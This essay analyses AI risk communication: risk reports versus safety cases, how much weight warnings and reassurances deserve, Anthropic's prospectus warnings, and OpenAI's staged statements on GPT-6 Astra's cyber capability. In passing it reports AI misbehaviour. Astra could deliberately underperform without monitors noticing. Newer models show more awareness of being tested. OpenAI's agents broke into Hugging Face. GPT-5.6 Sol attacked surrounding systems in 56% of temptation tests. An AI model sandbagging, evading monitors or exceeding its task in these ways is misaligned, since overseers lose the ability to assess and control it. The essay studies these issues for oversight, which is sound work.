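In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step, with evidence, why it believes its system is safe enough for a particular use. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues that AI companies should instead publish reports that give the evidence both for and against danger. These reports would describe incidents, failures to follow the company's own procedures, the views of relevant employees, and risks that the company has too little evidence to rule out. They would not need to state an overall level of risk if they contained all the significant information a reader would need to estimate one.

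The main argument is that researchers writing to show that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. The pressure is worse if the company would release the model even if they failed, because the document then serves mostly to make the company look good. Redwood Research also doubts that companies would write serious safety cases about the dangers it fears most. Since experts disagree so widely about AI risk, a compilation of evidence would be useful to more of them than one side's argument.

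Critics can object that a company that builds something dangerous should have to show that it is safe, and that a report that merely lists evidence might suggest the company can proceed unless someone proves the opposite. The difference between these approaches is greatest when evidence is scarce. Suppose an honest investigation leaves a reader's estimate where it began, at a 10% chance that the risk is high. The same findings could be described as "the company cannot show that its model is safe", which sounds like a reason to stop, or as "there is no compelling evidence of danger", which sounds like permission to continue. Companies can also hide unwelcome evidence or avoid looking for it.

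Redwood Research accepts that the burden of proof should fall on developers, but expects that demanding safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws would not be enough to make anyone act. As a compromise, it proposes that developers say when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. They could also include a safety case in the risk report, where others would criticise it.

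This compromise is better than either document alone, because the burden of proof does not have to depend on the type of document. A regulator could require a risk report with evidence on both sides and still forbid release unless the evidence showed that the risk was below a limit. The critics are right that somebody has to set such a rule, because without one a company can publish a frank account of alarming evidence and release the model anyway.

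Anthropic's experience suggests that a new name is not enough to change how people think. It called its February document a risk report but framed its staff survey around ruling a capability out. METR noticed this because it had seen the survey questions. Redwood Research would go further and ideally have outsiders write the report, with the same access as employees but independent of the company's management. These outsiders would also tell readers whether the company's redactions had removed important evidence of risk.

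## Why warnings and reassurances do not count equally

Readers should rarely give the warnings and reassurances in a risk report equal weight, even if outsiders wrote it. One reason is that a warning may reduce the speaker's sales or invite regulation, while a reassurance usually helps the speaker. The evidence behind them also differs, because a single test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but tests that fail to find one never quite show that the model lacks it. Wording matters too, since two phrases can express the same probability while one draws attention to the event and the other to its absence.

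### What a reluctant warning is worth

A hypothetical developer says "low" in 95% of cases where its models are safe and 70% of cases where they are unsafe, and otherwise issues a warning. A reader initially believes there is a 10% chance that the models are unsafe. At that rate, 100 of 1,000 cases would be unsafe and 900 safe. The developer would say "low" 925 times, and 70 of those cases would be unsafe, so hearing "low" reduces the reader's estimate from 10% to about 8%. It would issue 75 warnings, and 30 of those cases would be unsafe, so a warning raises the estimate from 10% to 40%.

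"Low" has little effect on the odds of danger because this developer would probably have said it whether or not there was danger. The warning multiplies those odds by 6 (its likelihood ratio), while "low" multiplies them by only 0.74.

If the developer also warned in 20% of safe cases, because warnings protect it from lawsuits or bring publicity, there would be 180 false alarms alongside the 30 justified warnings. A reader who saw a warning would then put the chance that the model is unsafe at only about 14%. The table also includes an alarmist developer, which almost never says "low" when its models are unsafe and often warns when they are safe.

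| Developer | Says "low" if safe | Says "low" if unsafe | Chance of danger after "low" | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to warn | 95% | 70% | 7.6% | 40% |
| Sometimes warns for its own benefit | 80% | 70% | 8.9% | 14% |
| Alarmist | 50% | 2% | 0.4% | 18% |

A reassurance from the alarmist is more informative than a warning, because it divides the odds of danger by 25, while a warning less than doubles them. Warnings are therefore not inherently more credible than reassurances. A statement is most informative when the speaker would normally prefer to say the opposite.

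Someone who thinks Anthropic exaggerates danger for attention should therefore find its "low" ratings unusually reassuring, unless they think the company benefits both from alarm about AI in general and from calm about its own current products. In that case, neither kind of statement would go against its interests.

### How investors treat good and bad news

The closest field evidence comes from companies' forecasts of their own profits. Managers know more than investors about future profits and usually gain from a higher share price, so they have a reason to exaggerate good news. In *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts* (2003), Amy Hutton, Gregory Miller and Douglas Skinner studied 278 forecasts that American companies made in the mid-1990s.

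The researchers also looked at what managers said alongside each forecast. Some managers gave only general explanations, which the researchers called "soft talk". Others made verifiable statements about the future, such as a sales forecast that investors could later compare with the accounts.

Bad-news forecasts moved share prices whether or not managers added anything, but good-news forecasts did so only when managers added verifiable statements. Managers seemed to understand this, since they made verifiable statements more often with good news but used soft talk about equally often with both.

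If readers treated AI developers the way investors treat managers, they would take a warning seriously on its own but want checkable details before accepting a rating of "low". That is a sensible starting point, but the comparison has limits. Investors eventually see actual profits and can punish managers who misled them, whereas no one will ever see the true probability of an AI catastrophe.

Supporting details also provide weaker evidence for an AI developer's safety claim than for a company's profit forecast. Profit is revenue minus costs, so a credible sales forecast directly supports a profit forecast. No such formula connects the coverage of a biological-weapons filter to the probability of an attack.

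Share prices also measure credibility as investors perceived it, though investors have good reason to judge carefully because their money is at stake. Bad news sometimes serves a manager's interests. For example, a manager who is about to receive stock options priced at the current share price benefits if that price is temporarily low.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic's share prospectus is a good test of the idea that warnings are always against the speaker's interest. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It publicly filed the prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October.

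Anthropic's IPO filing warns that AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse, replicate or weaponise them or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company acknowledges this concern exists even "within our organization".

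Such a warning is less remarkable than it looks, because American law gives companies selling shares a strong reason to include it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement that leaves out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading, while including an unnecessary warning rarely leads to a lawsuit. The company, its directors and the banks that underwrite the sale can all be liable for an omission.

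Suppose Anthropic's lawyers would include the warning in 99% of cases where AI is extremely dangerous and 90% of cases where it is not. A reader who initially saw a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous would raise that estimate to only 10.9% after reading the warning.

That calculation may discount the warning too much, because prospectuses do not routinely mention human extinction. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report on an earlier draft, says that few public companies, if any, have ever issued such a warning. The draft devoted roughly 80 of its 261 main pages to risk factors, compared with about 38 of 277 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

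However, Anthropic's staff had already made the warning hard to leave out of the prospectus. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and warned publicly about superhuman AI, and Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10%. If the prospectus had ignored the subject, investors who later lost money could have cited both posts. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argued at the time that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with little consequence, and that doing so had set its products apart, but that discussing it in a document signed by its officers was different. Readers who had seen the posts probably learned little more from the warning in the prospectus.

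Some critics thought Anthropic's prospectus was not alarming enough. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that it barely covers the risks to people other than investors, and calls for a second prospectus. A company can meet its legal duty to mention a risk without emphasizing it much.

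Less dramatic passages are more informative. According to the Reuters report, Anthropic writes that its models' potential awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The sentence describes a current problem rather than one that "could" happen, and it weakens the company's "low" ratings, which depend partly on such tests. Nolan also quotes a warning that Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline". These admissions may also protect the company in court, but they give readers a specific reason to trust its reassurances less.

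Despite the warnings, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

Investors may have believed the warning and bought the shares anyway. The warning had been public for weeks, so they could already have allowed for it in the offer price. Extinction would also wipe out every other investment. thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if its AI killed everyone. Share prices therefore reveal almost nothing about whether investors believe a forecast of extinction, although they can show whether investors believe a profit forecast.

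On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him saying the company would not bend to business or political pressure. But the prospectus describes a continuous series of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", and thezvi concludes from it that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. When the two conflict, the prospectus deserves more weight, because a misleading prospectus is much easier to challenge in court than a broad promise about the future.

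### Do companies profit from alarm?

Some critics argue that AI companies warn about AI's risks because doing so benefits them. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, suggests that the companies hoped to gain politically before the US midterm elections and financially from their share listings. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies also seemed to want to set the terms of their own safety rules.

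Politicians have also raised this charge. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. The British minister Darren Jones acknowledged claims of "marketing hype" before the share sales, but wrote that governments had to step in either way, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. That makes it unlikely that the company invented its concerns for the share sale, but it doesn't rule out that a reputation for caution has helped to sell its products all along.

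OpenAI's reply was stronger because it cited a step that held back the company's own work. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, noted that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier two-week pause, delays to research and a monitoring system that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company that only wanted publicity could have got it with less disruption. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, so the company needed to repair its security whether or not it feared a larger catastrophe.

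The charge that warnings are marketing is most plausible for general warnings about superintelligence. These apply to every developer, so they put the speaker at little disadvantage to its rivals, and they can attract attention and influence over new laws. The charge is less plausible when a developer warns about its own model, because the warning may delay a product, though it also advertises how capable the product is. It is least plausible when a developer admits that a safeguard has failed, because the admission brings almost no benefit beyond a reputation for honesty.

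Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing dangers, such as military uses of AI that kill people. Her criticism could be true even if every warning about extinction were sincere and well founded.

A warning that benefits the developer can also be correct. In the example, the warning raised the reader's estimate from 10% to 14% even though the developer sometimes warned for its own benefit. This motive gives readers a reason to discount the warning, but to ignore it entirely they would need evidence that the developer would be just as likely to issue it if there were no danger.

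### Why a failed test proves less than a successful one

Testers who watch a model break into a well-protected computer know that it can do so. If it fails, they only know that it failed under their conditions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list three assumptions that a developer needs before it can treat a failure as evidence of safety:

1. The testers have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
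2. A model that fails the test tasks could not carry out the dangerous task by some other route.
3. The testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

Suppose a reader thinks each of the three assumptions has an independent 80% chance of being true, and that the tests would miss a dangerous capability if any of them were false. The tests would then detect the capability in 0.8³, or 51%, of the models that have it. Suppose they also wrongly detect it in 1% of the models that lack it. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a model has the capability would move to 98% if the tests detect it, but only to 33% if they don't.

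Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, since they can give testers more access to a model than the public gets. They see no current way to justify the third assumption for a model that might cause harm on its own, because the model could deliberately underperform in testing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in adversarial tests, the model could underperform on purpose without the company's monitors noticing. This makes a low score on a dangerous-capability test less reassuring. It does not show that Astra hides its abilities by choice, because OpenAI mostly saw such evasion when it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. The problem may be growing, since OpenAI found that the next version showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

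High test scores can mislead too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws, which memorisation could not easily explain.

### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

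OpenAI's statements about Astra show the difference between suspecting a capability and finding it. Under the company's safety framework, a model has Critical cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's statement | What a reader could conclude |
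|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Early results were strong enough to leave the question open |
| 18 August | Astra "may" be Critical | The question was still open, but OpenAI had already imposed its strictest controls |
| 1 September | "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold | OpenAI thought the capability was present and had working attacks to support this |

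The first statement was informative because OpenAI had placed earlier models one level lower, at High. But OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the evidence as preliminary and gives no probability. If the company rules out a level when the probability that a model has reached it is below 5%, and declares that the model has reached it when the probability is above 90%, "cannot rule out" could mean any probability from 5% to 90%.

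The press made the statement sound more definite. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called it "a designation", which suggests OpenAI had already assigned Astra to the Critical level, though the company did not do so until September.

By then OpenAI had much better evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. The model also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

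Those attacks prove that Astra could defeat two protected systems, but the framework's first condition refers to "many". Astra's system card also reports results from Irregular, an outside security laboratory. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

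Irregular's failures are evidence about how many systems Astra could defeat, but they do not disprove OpenAI's successes, since the targets and conditions differed. A reader in September could be almost certain that the model had produced dangerous attacks, and somewhat less certain that it met the definition of Critical.

A precautionary classification makes this distinction harder to see. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules in August because Astra might be Critical, which was sensible, since waiting for proof could have been dangerous. But a developer uses the same controls for a suspected capability as for a confirmed one, so outsiders can't tell from the controls whether the capability has been confirmed. On 18 August, the company added to the confusion by writing that it had "determined that Astra models may have" the capability, which sounds like a finding but means only that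 the capability is possible.

If a developer takes precautions more readily, its statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability becomes weaker evidence that the model has it. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that a model has a capability, and the developer says "cannot rule out" for 95% of models that have it. If the developer also says so for 10% of models that lack it, the reader's estimate should rise to 70%. If it says so for half of them, the estimate should rise only to 32%. The second policy may be safer, but its warnings should alarm readers less.

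*Path to Astra* also contains the reassurance that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI bases this partly on tests in which it tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a real improvement under test conditions, but the absence of attacks is reassuring only to the extent that the tests were realistic and Astra did not recognise them as tests. OpenAI's finding of danger therefore deserves more confidence than its reassurance, even though the company published both on the same day.

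Scores below a threshold have a similar weakness. Astra scored 78.05% on a test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, equivalent to fixing 32 of them. OpenAI notes that this was below its indicative threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement. If the bugs were a random sample of such problems, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be between 63% and 88%. thezvi reports that OpenAI placed a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at the High level in November. This doesn't show that the September judgement about the earlier model was wrong, but the reassurance applied to OpenAI's best public model for only a few months.

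### Phrases that point in opposite directions

A statement's wording can also lead readers to expect an event or to doubt it, independently of the probability behind the statement. *Yes, But It Is Uncertain* (1995), by the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, reports that people tend to complete "It is possible that the treatment will help, because…" with reasons why it would work, and "It is uncertain whether the treatment will help, because…" with reasons why it might not.

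Teigen and Brun tested whether this difference in wording affects decisions in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999). Participants read about a woman with migraines who was considering a new treatment. About 91% recommended it when told there was "some possibility" it would help, compared with about 32% when told this was "quite uncertain". Yet people gave the two phrases nearly the same numerical probability, a little over 30%.

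A developer that estimates a 5% chance that its model has a dangerous capability could honestly write that the model is "very unlikely" to have it or that the developer "cannot rule out" the capability. The first phrase suggests that work can continue, and the second suggests that precautions are needed. A company that wanted to reassure readers could choose the first without misstating the probability. Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" both reassures and warns, which may be why readers with different views can each find support in it.

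The migraine decision in Teigen and Brun's study was hypothetical, and a phrase's slant may matter less in other decisions. In Jenkins and colleagues' experiments on volcanoes, floods and fires, people's intended actions hardly changed when a forecaster said "20%" instead of "unlikely". But those experiments compared a word with a number, while Teigen and Brun compared two phrases that point in opposite directions. Choosing between two such phrases probably has a larger effect than choosing between a word and a number.

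### What numbers would change

Numbers do the most to reduce the asymmetry of language. "Very unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening more clearly than "five percent" does. Some asymmetry remains because a writer can still choose between "only 5%" and "as much as 5%", or between a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 99% chance of avoiding one. Teigen and Brun argued in *Ambiguous Probabilities* (2000) that even 30% on its own can express either a possibility or a doubt, depending on the context.

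The asymmetry of interest would remain if developers gave numerical estimates. A developer that would write "low" to protect its business could write "0.1%" for the same reason, and cheap-talk theory predicts that its reassurances would still convey less precise information about risk than its warnings.

Numerical estimates can show readers that a test that finds no dangerous capability is less conclusive than one that finds it, but they cannot remove that difference. A developer whose tests found nothing could publish the 33% chance that the capability is there anyway, instead of writing that it found no evidence of danger.

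Numerical estimates would help most by separating precautions from findings. On 7 August, OpenAI could have published its probability that full testing would place Astra at the Critical level. A figure of 10% would have shown that the new controls were mainly a precaution, while 80% would have shown that the company expected to confirm the capability. OpenAI gave its own answer 25 days later, so people could have scored this forecast about dangerous AI within weeks. Ideally, an outside tester would decide the result, because a developer that judged its own forecasts could choose the result that matched them.
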